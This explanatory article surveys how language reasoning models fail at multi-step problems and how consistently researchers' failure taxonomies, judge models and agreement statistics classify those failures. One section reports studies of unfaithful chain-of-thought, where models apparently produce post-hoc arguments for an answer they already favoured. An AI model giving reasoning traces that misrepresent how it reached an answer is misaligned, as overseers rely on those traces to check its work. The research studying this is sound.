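# How language models fail at multi-step reasoning, and how reliably the failures can be classified

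## What is being classified when a model gets a multi-step problem wrong?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Reasoning models do better than ordinary language models at mathematics, programming and logic, where an answer depends on several steps, but they still get multi-step problems wrong in various ways. Researchers often sort these errors into named categories and report the share of failures in each. How informative these shares are depends on what the categories mean and whether two people who read the same failure would put it in the same category.

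### Reasoning models and their traces

OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. By February 2026, reasoning models had become mainstream, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers call the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer a chain of thought, a reasoning trace, or a trace. It may be three lines long for a short sum and can run to tens of thousands of tokens for a hard problem.

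*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why writing the steps down helps. Common model designs do a bounded amount of computation for each token, so a model cannot take extra steps within a single token when a problem is harder. Once it writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem. The trace is also useful to outsiders, because companies often keep their models' internal workings private, leaving the written steps as the only part of the process that others can inspect.

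Researchers disagree about what the traces represent. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a prominent critique by Apple researchers, who described an "illusion of thinking", with the successes of the same class of models, which won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, in May 2026, solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. These successes do not establish how the written steps relate to the answer.

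### Marking an answer

A benchmark is a set of problems with a method of marking. The simplest method compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. The reference answer may be wrong for the question the model saw. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested twelve models on mathematical word problems in eleven languages and found an example. In the source text, five complexes have eight vacant apartments each, 40 in all. In the Chinese translation, every apartment is vacant, so the correct answer is 500. The reference answer is still 40, so a model that solves the Chinese problem correctly is marked wrong.

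Other problems have many acceptable answers, or answers too large to compare at a glance. For these, researchers write a verifier, a program that checks an output against exact rules. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) uses verifiers or simulators to mark its 22 spatial tasks. In one, the model places two line segments to cut a square into a required set of polygons, and any placement that produces the right pieces passes. In another, the model reshapes a landscape, and a simulator models where rainwater collects on it.

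Marking of this kind also determines which responses count as failures. An answer to a word problem is either right or wrong, but about half of Vira and Harris's tasks allow partial credit, so they counted every response scoring below 0.6 as a failure and examined all of them.

### Why a score does not explain a failure

A tank contains 100 litres of water. It loses 10% of its contents on each of two days and then gains 5 litres. The first loss leaves 90 litres, the second loss of 9 litres leaves 81, and the gain brings the total to 86.

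Suppose three models attempt this problem. The first computes 90, then 81, and submits 81. The second reaches 86, but while checking its work it replaces the two daily losses with a single loss of 20% and submits 85. The third submits a statement that the answer cannot be determined from the information given. The reference answer is 86, so all three score zero, and an accuracy table would not distinguish between their failures.

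The responses have little else in common. Every step in the response that ends at 81 is true, but the steps do not answer the question. The response that ends at 85 contains the right answer and would have passed if it had stopped there. The refusal contains no work to examine. These are examples of three families of failure that recur in the research: work that is wrong as a whole although each part is right, reasoning that runs too long or becomes unstable, and evasion of the task.

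Vira and Harris introduce their failure analysis by remarking that scores show "that a model fails but not why". Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model may reach the right answer by recalling a memorised item or exploiting a regularity in the question's wording, and a score cannot distinguish either from sound reasoning. Failure studies usually start with responses marked wrong, so they miss most of these cases.

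### One label or several

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure broadly, as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. The survey classifies published research by the type of reasoning involved, such as formal logic or physical interaction with an environment, and by the type of weakness. A weakness may be fundamental to the model's design, specific to an application, or a lack of robustness, where small changes to a question alter the result.

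That scheme organises a body of research. Benchmark studies use "failure taxonomy" more narrowly, to mean a set of named categories into which someone sorts failed responses one at a time. The designer has to decide early whether a response can receive more than one label.

Vira and Harris allow exactly one label per failure, from a list of five, so that each failure counts once and the totals can be compared across tasks and models. *TuringSpace* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from programs, also allows one label. That label names the root cause, which is the earliest error without which the attempt would most likely have passed.

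The rule is sensible, but the rater still has to use some judgement. In the tank response that ends at 85, the false step is the single loss of 20%, and the response would have passed without it. It would also have passed if, before that step, the model had not reopened a finished calculation. The rater has to decide whether an unnecessary check is itself an error. If the rater counts it as one, the response moves from "wrong arithmetic" to "too much reasoning".

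The list of categories matters as much as the rule. Vira and Harris define runaway overthinking as extended reasoning that never produces a usable output. Many readers would call the response that ends at 85 overthinking, but it does not fit this definition because it produces a usable output. The response that ends at 81 could go under their label for correct local logic with a globally inconsistent solution, or under their label for solving an easier problem and silently dropping a constraint. Beesetty's taxonomy has a category for a model that explicitly mentions a required part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. The response that ends at 81 fits that category only if its trace mentioned the 5 litres at some point.

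Allowing several labels per response reduces the need to choose between them. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that have to explore a scene to gather evidence, uses overlapping labels such as a difficult view, a repeated search or incomplete coverage of the area. Annotators assign the labels by hand and must cite the video frame or action that supports each one. Because the labels overlap, their shares no longer add up to 100% or identify a single cause. In a separate count from the same study, reports of obstacles were common in both failed and successful episodes, so their frequency among the failures explains little about why those episodes failed.

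Some studies collect several labels for a failure and publish only one. Beesetty's procedure first checked each response for evidence of each category separately, quoting the relevant passage or recording that there was none. A program then tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. Of 1,546 failures by the twelve models, 775 contained evidence of more than one category. For those responses, the published label depended on the order of the tests, which the final percentages don't show.

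### Who assigns the labels

A rater is any person or model that assigns a label to a response. Because traces are long and a benchmark can yield thousands of failures, researchers often use a language model as the rater, called a judge model. Vira and Harris used a version of GPT-5.2 as their judge. For each failed attempt, it received the original prompt, the output, the trace if available, a description of the task and the verifier's result. It returned a label, a confidence score and a short justification.

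*TuringSpace* used both a model and a human rater. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 380 failures of the three strongest models, with access to the screenshots and the puzzle program, which it could run to replay an attempt. One of the researchers then labelled all 380 again, and the published figures use the human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the three models being rated. Similarly, in Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the twelve models tested. This overlap does not show that the labels are biased, but it is a reason to want an independent second rater.

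Two raters can agree by luck, especially when one category is much more common than the rest. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give as:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two raters read the same 100 failures, and each marks 20 as "gave up" and 80 as "other". If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 68% of the failures on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

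Kappa in this form requires exactly two raters and one category per item. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of raters and can be used when ratings are missing. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For studies that allow several labels per item, Moons and Vandervieren treat each category as a separate yes-or-no decision. They sum the agreement beyond chance across all categories and divide it by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

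All of these statistics measure consistency. Two raters who share a misunderstanding will score well, and a low score does not show which of them is wrong.

### What a trace is evidence of

A trace may not record how the model arrived at its answer, though raters often treat it as if it does. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. They distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. The tank trace that ends at 81 might be a fully faithful record of an incomplete calculation.

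Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces by asking models the same question in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, it reasoned from the hemispheres the two places are in. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example for that question, the model argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model already favoured "no" and produced the argument afterwards.

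Across 4,834 such pairs, the share that met the researchers' criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small extended-thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models have since been replaced. The researchers do not rule out the alternative explanation that changing the wording changes which facts a model recalls.

More recent evidence comes from a much simpler task, counting identical items in a sequence. For *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) read all 697 incorrect traces in their sample. In 434 of them, the model's answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a counting method without doing any counting, some broke off early, and some contradicted the answer. Correct answers could also be impossible to derive from the trace. One model gave the right total of 198 after abandoning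 its written tally at 93.

Counting identical items is an unusual task, because a note made partway through cannot be matched to a place in the sequence, so the figure of 434 can't be assumed to hold for word problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites contrary evidence from 2025 that traces tended to be faithful when the model needed the written steps to succeed, and many multi-step problems probably require those steps. Nwadike and colleagues describe a direct test, in which someone alters a step that ought to matter and sees whether the answer changes. If someone edits the tank trace to read 70 litres after the second day and the model still answers 86, the model probably did not use the written step to reach its answer. The failure studies described here assign their labels without running this test on each response.

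A label therefore describes the text. For the response that ends at 81, a rater can establish that the trace never adds the 5 litres, but cannot tell from the trace alone whether the model lost track of them or took them into account somewhere and failed to use the result. Raters do not always see the original trace, either. Dai and Fan note that some providers show only a summarised paraphrase of a hidden trace, and they say that their own classification "describes what the trace displays". Vira and Harris had no access to a trace from Gemini 3 Pro, so their judge model labelled its failures from the output and the verifier's result, while for other models it could also read the reasoning.

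## How are failure categories made, and do different studies arrive at the same ones?

Some researchers write failure categories in advance and sort failures into them, while others describe each failure first and then group the descriptions into categories. Categories written in advance stay the same for every task and model, but they don't cover failures that their designers did not expect. Building categories from the failures can reveal unexpected ones, but the results depend on which failures are sampled and who groups them.

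### A list written in advance

Vira and Harris wrote five labels for the failures on their spatial benchmark:

- Evasion/Forfeit: the model declines the task, or returns an empty or placeholder answer.
- Trivialized/Misframed: the model solves a different or easier problem and silently drops constraints.
- Runaway Overthinking: the model reasons at length but never produces a usable answer.
- Local-Only: the model's local logic is correct, but its solution is inconsistent as a whole.
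- Near-Miss: the answer is mostly correct and fails only one of the verifier's checks.

In their example of Local-Only, a model had to cut a square into a required set of polygons. It reasoned correctly about the number of regions and submitted two valid line segments, but these produced a four-sided piece where the task required a five-sided one. In their example of Near-Miss, a model had to classify a series of squares by the labels at their corners and got all of them right except one borderline case. The two examples are more alike than the definitions suggest. Each answer has one wrong item and is otherwise acceptable, so a rater could defend labeling the polygon answer Near-Miss too.

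The list also has no label for an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model miscalculates a coordinate early on and builds the rest of its answer on it. The model has not evaded the task, swapped it for an easier one or run on without answering. Local-Only does not fit because the local logic is wrong, and Near-Miss does not fit if the final answer is far off. The judge model still has to choose one of the five labels, because there is no "other". Local-Only is probably the most natural choice, and if the judge picks it, the share reported for Local-Only includes some failures that began with a local error.

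### From a verifier's report to a label

Vira and Harris wrote a "task card" for each task to make the judge's choices more consistent. Each card sets out what the task asks for, the required format, the rules that the verifier checks and how to decide between labels. The paper prints the card for Delaunay triangulation, in which the model must join a set of points into triangles so that the circle through each triangle's corners contains none of the other points. For points in general position, only one answer is correct, so the verifier can compare the model's triangles with it and report which are missing and which are extra.

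The card connects the evidence to the labels as follows:

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| Many missing or extra triangles | Local-Only |
| One or a few mismatched triangles | Near-Miss |
| No readable list of triangles | Evasion/Forfeit |
| Wrong format, although the task is simply framed | Trivialized/Misframed |
| Long, unstable output with mixed error signals | Runaway Overthinking |

In the paper's worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a set of 28 points and returned a well-formed list of triangles with many missing and many extra. The judge labelled the answer Local-Only, with a confidence of 0.90.

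The line between Local-Only and Near-Miss depends partly on the number of errors. The general definition of Near-Miss refers to a single failed check, but that cannot separate the two labels here because any well-formed wrong answer fails the same single check, the comparison with the correct set of triangles. The card instead uses the number of wrong triangles and gives no threshold for "many".

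That number also depends on the size of the problem. A four-sided shape can be divided into two triangles along either diagonal, and a model that picks the wrong diagonal gets both triangles wrong. If it makes the same mistake in a 28-point problem, where the correct answer might have about 45 triangles, it still gets only two wrong. The same mistake could therefore look like a complete failure in the small problem and a nearly correct answer in the large one.

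A high count also does not establish that the local logic was correct, because a model that listed triangles at random would get much the same report from the verifier. Distinguishing the two cases requires the model's reasoning, but the card lists a summary of that reasoning as an optional input. Gemini 3 Pro's traces were unavailable, so a Local-Only label for it on this task may mean little more than that its answer was readable and far from correct.

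A different problem arises when a model works through the whole triangulation but submits it in a form that the program cannot read. This is a format failure, but the card's rule for unreadable output allows only Evasion/Forfeit or Trivialized/Misframed. The Evasion/Forfeit share can therefore include models that made a serious attempt.

Runaway Overthinking is defined differently in the main text and on the card. If a model reasons until it reaches its output limit and returns nothing, the failure is Runaway Overthinking under the main text's definition, because the model never produced a usable answer, but Evasion/Forfeit under the card's, because there is no readable list of triangles. The card's description of overthinking, which mentions "mixed error signals", seems to require some output to check. The apparent frequency of giving up relative to overthinking therefore depends partly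 on which definition the judge followed.

Vira and Harris report no human check of the labels and no second judge. They call their GPT-5.2 judge independent, but GPT-5.2 was also one of the three models they tested. The confidence scores that flag ambiguous cases are the same judge's ratings of its own labels.

### A different fixed list

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, also gave a judge model a fixed list of five categories, but theirs has almost nothing in common with the spatial one. They studied mathematical reasoning in English and nine other languages. Their categories are:

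- Problem Comprehension: the model misreads the objective, a constraint or a key term.
- Conceptual: it lacks or misuses a fact, formula or theorem.
- Reasoning: it draws an invalid inference from correct concepts.
- Calculation: it makes an arithmetic or algebraic slip in a correct plan.
- Output Generation: the output breaks the required format or becomes unstable.

This list has three categories for ordinary mistakes and none for giving up. Its Output Generation category covers both forgetting to put the final answer in a box and endlessly repeating the same phrase, which other studies separate.

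The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each response by its most critical mistake. Native speakers then reviewed 20 labels in each of four languages. Barua and colleagues report high agreement but give no figure, so the result cannot be compared with a kappa from another study.

### Categories built from the failures

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, work in the opposite direction. ErrorMap is their method for building a taxonomy from any collection of wrong responses, and ErrorAtlas is the general taxonomy they built with it. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for every step:

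1. The model receives a question, a wrong response, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires and checks the wrong response against each requirement, quoting evidence.
2. It identifies the first major error, summarises it and gives it a short title in its own words. The researchers chose the first major error because the steps after it are likely to be flawed as well.
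3. It reads the titles in batches and groups them into categories, revising the list with each new batch. The researchers asked for at most 25 categories, with no overlaps and no vague names such as "Other".
4. It assigns each title to the single most relevant category, or to "Other" if none fits.

The model can then repeat the grouping inside each category to produce up to three levels.

One of the paper's examples shows how much detail this process loses. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. It found that 10³ + 10³ + 1³ = 2001 and wrote out all three orderings, but submitted only one. It had also stopped its search early, without ruling out solutions made of smaller numbers. The analysing model recorded both shortcomings and titled the response "Incomplete solution set".

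Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this response to illustrate the category Missing Required Element, which covers omissions of required content. By their definitions, the response could also go under Incomplete Reasoning, which covers a missing proof or justification, or Counting/Enumeration Error, which includes omitted cases. A model assigns the categories from the titles, and this title leaves unclear whether the proof or the answer was incomplete.

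ErrorAtlas is based on roughly 7,000 wrong responses, about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. The datasets cover mathematics, science, medicine, programming and the use of software tools. ErrorAtlas has 17 top-level categories. Besides Missing Required Element and Incomplete Reasoning, those closest to the three families are Specification Misinterpretation (the model misunderstands what the task requires), Answer Selection Error (it chooses the wrong option or maps its solution to the wrong choice) and Inappropriate Refusal. Output Formatting Error is a separate category.

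None of the 17 categories describes reasoning that never ends. The closest is Irrelevant/Extraneous Content, which has a subcategory for redundant verbosity. The sample may explain the gap, because several of the models the paper compares by name, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B, are older and do not write a long trace before answering. The method also requires a response with enough content to analyse. The taxonomy therefore provides little evidence about how often newer reasoning models fail to stop.

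The subcategories are another reason not to rely on category names alone. Empty output is classified under Missing Required Element, whereas Vira and Harris would call it evasion. Inappropriate Refusal includes the subcategory "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", which is the opposite of a refusal. Mistakes in matching a solution to an answer option appear under both Missing Required Element and Answer Selection Error, despite the instruction to avoid overlaps.

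### How well ErrorMap's categories hold up

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested their method more thoroughly than Vira and Harris did, though mostly with another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the examiner. They report three main results from automated checks:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of 7,049 failures that fit one of the 17 categories | 95.2% |
| Category accuracy: how often the examiner preferred the assigned category to a random alternative | 92% on average |
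| Analysis accuracy: how often the examiner accepted the explanation of an individual error | 91.1% on average |

High coverage is easy to reach with categories as broad as Logical Reasoning Error, and it does not show that failures were assigned to the right categories. The test of category accuracy is also fairly lenient, because the examiner saw the assigned category beside only one randomly chosen alternative. With 17 categories, the alternative most easily confused with the assigned one would appear in only about 1 in 16 trials, so an examiner could score well without being able to tell Missing Required Element from Incomplete Reasoning. In the check of individual explanations, the examiner judged an analysis it was given and did not have to find the error itself.

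In the most informative check, the researchers reworded the prompt for the first stage, ran it again and compared the new error titles with the original ones. The average similarity, measured by a program that compares the meanings of short texts, was 53%. They then examined 100 examples by hand. In 45 the titles shared the same underlying idea, and in 30 they differed only in how specific they were. In the other 25 they described different errors, so the new wording had changed the diagnosis before any grouping took place. The researchers suggest that this may be because one mistake can have several reasonable descriptions.

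They also rebuilt the taxonomy twice and matched the new categories to the old ones by hand. With a larger sample, different examples and a reworded prompt, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller model and half the original sample, 52% did, including eight of the ten most common.

The researchers matched some categories loosely, pairing Naming/Symbol Error, for example, with a new category called "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". The rare categories changed the most. The larger run added a category for empty responses, and the smaller run had no category for refusals. The sample and the model that does the grouping can therefore affect whether evasion appears as a category.

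The only comparison with human labels concerns MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose creators had analysed GPT-4o's mistakes by hand. ErrorMap produced five categories for this benchmark, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's failures were distributed among them much as in the manual analysis. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only totals, and two raters can reach the same totals while disagreeing about many individual responses.

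### Sorting by type of reasoning

The survey by Song and colleagues arranges published findings in a grid. The rows are three types of reasoning. Informal reasoning relies on intuitive and social judgement, formal reasoning applies explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code, and embodied reasoning depends on physical interaction with an environment. The columns are the three types of weakness described earlier: fundamental weaknesses, application-specific weaknesses and lack of robustness.

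A failure can fit more than one category. Song and colleagues treat cognitive biases, such as being swayed by the order of information, as fundamental failures that also show up as a lack of robustness. They describe failures to infer other people's beliefs as application-specific limitations that often also make models less robust.

This scheme cannot replace a list of labels for single responses. Identifying a lack of robustness requires comparing several answers. The scheme would also put all three wrong answers to the tank problem under formal reasoning, because the problem is arithmetic. It is more useful for checking what a benchmark leaves out. A taxonomy developed on mathematical problems, for instance, has not been tested on informal or embodied reasoning.

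### Where the lists agree

*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines human inspection with a program that checks every step. It tests eight models on puzzles about the order of events. A typical puzzle states how some events relate in time and asks whether another relation follows. The models had to write each step in a fixed format so that the program, a solver, could compare it with what the given facts imply.

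The solver's results define two categories exactly. Answer Misalignment means that every step is valid but the final answer is wrong. Spurious Guessing means that the answer is right but at least one step is invalid. The solver tests the validity of each step more strictly than a judge model does, but it does not test whether the steps are enough to establish the answer. If a model only restates the given facts and then guesses wrongly, the response counts as Answer Misalignment because no step is invalid, even though the model never derived an answer.

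For other failures, Zhou and colleagues read a sample, drew up categories and then wrote scripts to apply some of them to the rest. One category, Reasoning Stagnation, describes a long trace that rephrases the given facts without making progress. For outputs that the program could not read, they separated broken formatting from two ways of reaching the token limit. In a Reasoning Explosion, the chain of valid steps grows too long, while in a Degenerative Loop, the model repeats the same step or phrase until it reaches the limit. The limit was 8,192 tokens for every model, so some attempts classed as Reasoning Explosions might have finished with a higher one.

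The table below sorts the five studies' labels into the three families. The placement is approximate because none of the labels were designed around these families.

| Study | Wrong as a whole | Too long or unstable | Evasion | Fits none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vira and Harris | Local-Only; Trivialized/Misframed | Runaway Overthinking | Evasion/Forfeit | Near-Miss |
| Barua and colleagues | Problem Comprehension, in part | Output Generation, in part | No label | Conceptual; Reasoning; Calculation |
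| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Missing Required Element; Incomplete Reasoning; Specification Misinterpretation; Answer Selection Error | No label | Inappropriate Refusal | The other 12, including Logical Reasoning Error, Computation Error and Factual Error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Answer Misalignment; Reasoning Stagnation | Reasoning Explosion; Degenerative Loops; Reasoning Stagnation | No label | Direct Inference Error; Hallucination under Complexity; Format Non-Compliance |
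| Song and colleagues | No label | No label | No label | All, because the scheme sorts by type of reasoning and weakness |

The four studies that label responses all have some category for work that is wrong as a whole, but they define it differently. The tank response that ends at 81 fits two of Vira and Harris's labels. It would probably count as Missing Required Element in ErrorAtlas, and Barua and colleagues' judge might choose Problem Comprehension. The studies agree less on the other two families, because ErrorAtlas has no label for runaway reasoning and two of the studies have none for evasion.

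Most of the labels that fit none of the families describe ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong fact, a slip in arithmetic or an invalid inference. One of these, Direct Inference Error (drawing a wrong conclusion from the given facts), made up at least half of every model's logical failures in Zhou and colleagues' study. Near-Miss is unusual because it describes how close an answer is to being correct rather than what went wrong. Spurious Guessing is not in the table because the final answer is correct.

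Studies classify format failures differently. If a model works out a complete solution but submits it in a form the program cannot read, Vira and Harris may count the response as evasion. Barua and colleagues would group it with endless repetition, while ErrorAtlas has a separate label for it, as do Zhou and colleagues.

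## What does "locally right but globally wrong" mean, and how common is it?

Researchers describe at least three different faults as locally right but globally wrong:

- Every step is true, but together the steps do not answer the question. In the tank response that ends at 81, both losses are correct, but the model never adds the 5 litres.
- Every part obeys its own rule, but the whole breaks a constraint that applies to all the parts together.
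- Every step looks plausible, but one of them is false.

Checking each step against the evidence should eventually reveal a false one, but it won't reveal a problem when every step is true and the reasoning stops short or answers a different question.

### Valid parts that break a constraint on the whole

In the Two Segments task from Vira and Harris's Spatial Competence Benchmark, the model has to cut a square into a target set of regions, such as one pentagon, two quadrilaterals and one triangle, by placing two line segments with their ends on the square's boundary.

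Two segments that cross inside the square divide it into four regions. Each region's corners are the crossing point, two segment endpoints, and any corners of the square it contains. A region with none of the square's corners is therefore a triangle, a region with one is a quadrilateral, and a region with two is a pentagon. Putting one endpoint on the wrong side of a corner can move that corner from the pentagon to the triangle, which makes all four regions quadrilaterals. Both segments are still valid and there are still four regions, so a reader has to consider all four endpoints together to find the mistake.

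In the failed attempt mentioned earlier, the model produced a quadrilateral where the task required a pentagon. It had tried several placements and reasoned correctly about Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and regions. Counting the regions could not have revealed the mistake, because the count does not show their shapes.

Models usually solve this task. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63.0% of the task's 27 versions, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 88.9%. Across the whole benchmark, the judge model put 68% of Sonnet 4.5's failures under Local-Only, the label for correct local logic but an inconsistent solution. The share fell to 44% when Sonnet 4.5 could run code and search the web. Both figures probably include some ordinary mistakes, because the judge had no label for them.

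*ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) reports what looks like a similar gap between accuracy on single questions and accuracy across whole dialogues. The benchmark has 621 questions about 30 systems, such as weather models and oscillators, and groups some of the questions into dialogues of three to six turns. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-3 70B, all since replaced, answered 88% to 94% of single questions correctly but got every turn right in only 53% to 76% of dialogues.

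Thomas attributes this partly to models losing track of their earlier commitments, but notes that independent errors would produce much the same drop. A model that is right 92% of the time on each turn would complete 78% of three-turn dialogues and 61% of six-turn dialogues without a mistake. A failed dialogue contains at least one wrong answer by definition, so it is not a case of valid parts forming an invalid whole.

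All four models scored 0% on questions that combine several constraints. Guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the models share a misconception or the questions are flawed. Thomas says the models likely read "if A then B" as though it also meant "if B then A".

### Plausible steps with a false one among them

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use the term specious reasoning for a derivation that looks coherent but contains a subtle error. Their example is a Countdown puzzle, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The numbers were 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6, the target was 17, and the model had to use each number exactly once. It submitted:

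(67 − (8 × 6 + 12 / 6)) + ((74 − 74) × (88 − 10))

The arithmetic is correct. The first part comes to 67 − 50, or 17, and the second part uses up four unwanted numbers by multiplying by zero. But the expression uses 6 twice, and the list has only one 6. The model checked its use of the numbers several times, each time concluding that every number appeared once.

This example could also go under the previous heading, because each calculation is right but the expression as a whole breaks a rule, as in the failed partition of the square. Guan and colleagues count it as specious because the model broke the rule without noticing, and they list both reusing a number and making arithmetic mistakes as examples of subtle errors. The check in the trace is also false, so the example fits both descriptions.

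After a false step, a model often reaches an answer that is consistent with that step. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, added irrelevant but tempting information to some questions. Accuracy and correct reasoning both fell sharply, but the probability that the final answer followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, at 0.859 without the added information and 0.846 with it. The wrong answers therefore usually came with a complete derivation, and a reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed would have accepted them.

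Very capable models also make errors that are hard to spot. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written about unsolved mathematical problems, and less than a day later it withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

### Defining the local-global gap

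The most careful measurements concern responses in which every step is true. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, studied multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. They define three properties of a response, each with a value of 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

- Local soundness (L): the evidence and the earlier steps support every substantive step. A step is substantive if removing it would lose a claim, an inference or a calculation, so headings and plans do not count.
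- Alignment (A): the trace pursues what the question asks for.
- Closure (C): the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer to whatever question the trace pursues.

L is the product of the values for the individual steps, so one unsupported step makes L equal 0. A response is globally sufficient if A × C = 1. It falls into the local-global gap if L = 1 but A × C = 0.

The closure test assumes the trace's claims are true, so a trace can contain an invented fact and still be closed, as most of the economics answers probably were. Keeping the tests separate shows which link in a response has failed.

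Chu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a response from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The question was which of two films, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. The trace had five steps:

1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

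The model then answered *Please Give*. L = 1 because the passages support the first four steps and the fifth follows from them. A = 1 because the model compared the right two people on the right point. C = 0 because the claims in the trace establish *Moonstruck* as the answer, but the model submitted the other film. More evidence or reasoning would not have helped, because the trace already contained everything needed for the correct answer.

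Chu and colleagues divide the gap into three types according to the first link that fails. The table shows how each type might look for the same question, along with the number of cases they found:

| Type | What fails | For the *Moonstruck* question | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path deviation | The trace pursues a different target | It compares the films' release dates | 51 (35.2%) |
| Incomplete reasoning | The trace has the right target but never establishes the correct answer | It finds one director's birth year and stops | 25 (17.2%) |
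| Answer decoupling | The trace establishes the correct answer but the model submits another | The actual response | 69 (47.6%) |

The tank response that ends at 81 is locally right but globally wrong, but its error type depends on how a rater reads it. If the rater sees an attempt to find the final volume that stopped early, the error is incomplete reasoning. If the rater sees an attempt to find the volume after the losses, the error is path deviation, because the response answered a different question. Chu and colleagues' instructions do not fully settle which type applies, because they class a dropped constraint as misaligned but an unfinished inference as aligned.

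*TRACE* (2026), which scores how well a reasoning trace is argued, describes similar types of failure among well-argued responses with wrong answers. These include reasoning soundly about a misread question, reasoning correctly but then choosing the wrong option, and carrying a false premise through valid steps. Chu and colleagues would count the last type as locally unsound.

### How the researchers counted the cases

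Chu and colleagues drew 1,300 questions from three public benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Each question comes with the passages needed to answer it and some distractor passages. Two screeners first checked whether the passages supported exactly one answer and whether the reference answer matched it, and a third settled their disagreements. The screening removed 434 questions, including more than half of those from MuSiQue. The most common reasons were a missing link between facts and an ambiguous question, and 34 questions had a reference answer that did not match the evidence. Without the screening, benchmark defects could have been mistaken for reasoning failures.

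Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered the remaining 866 questions once, giving 2,598 responses. Two of six annotators labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and the closure before seeing the reference answer, so that the result would not influence how they judged the reasoning. Another annotator reviewed 823 responses, nearly a third of the total, almost always because the first two had disagreed on at least one label.

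Krippendorff's alpha between the first two annotators was 0.726 for step soundness, 0.739 for alignment, 0.797 for closure and 0.990 for answer correctness. They agreed 97.0% of the time on whether a response fell into the gap, with an alpha of 0.756, but the raw percentage is high partly because the gap is rare. When one annotator's labels put a response in the gap, the other's did too about 77% of the time. The annotators could usually recognise the category, but the final count of gap cases depends partly on the reviewer's decisions.

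### How common the gap was

The final labels divide the responses as follows:

| | Globally sufficient | Globally insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally sound | 1,914 | 145 | 2,059 |
| Locally unsound | 371 | 168 | 539 |
| Total | 2,285 | 313 | 2,598 |

The 145 gap cases make up 5.6% of all responses, 7.0% of the locally sound ones and 46.3% of the globally insufficient ones. Chu and colleagues emphasise the last figure, describing it as nearly half. That figure is accurate, but traces with at least one unsupported step were almost four times as common as gap cases, so it does not mean that the gap was the main problem.

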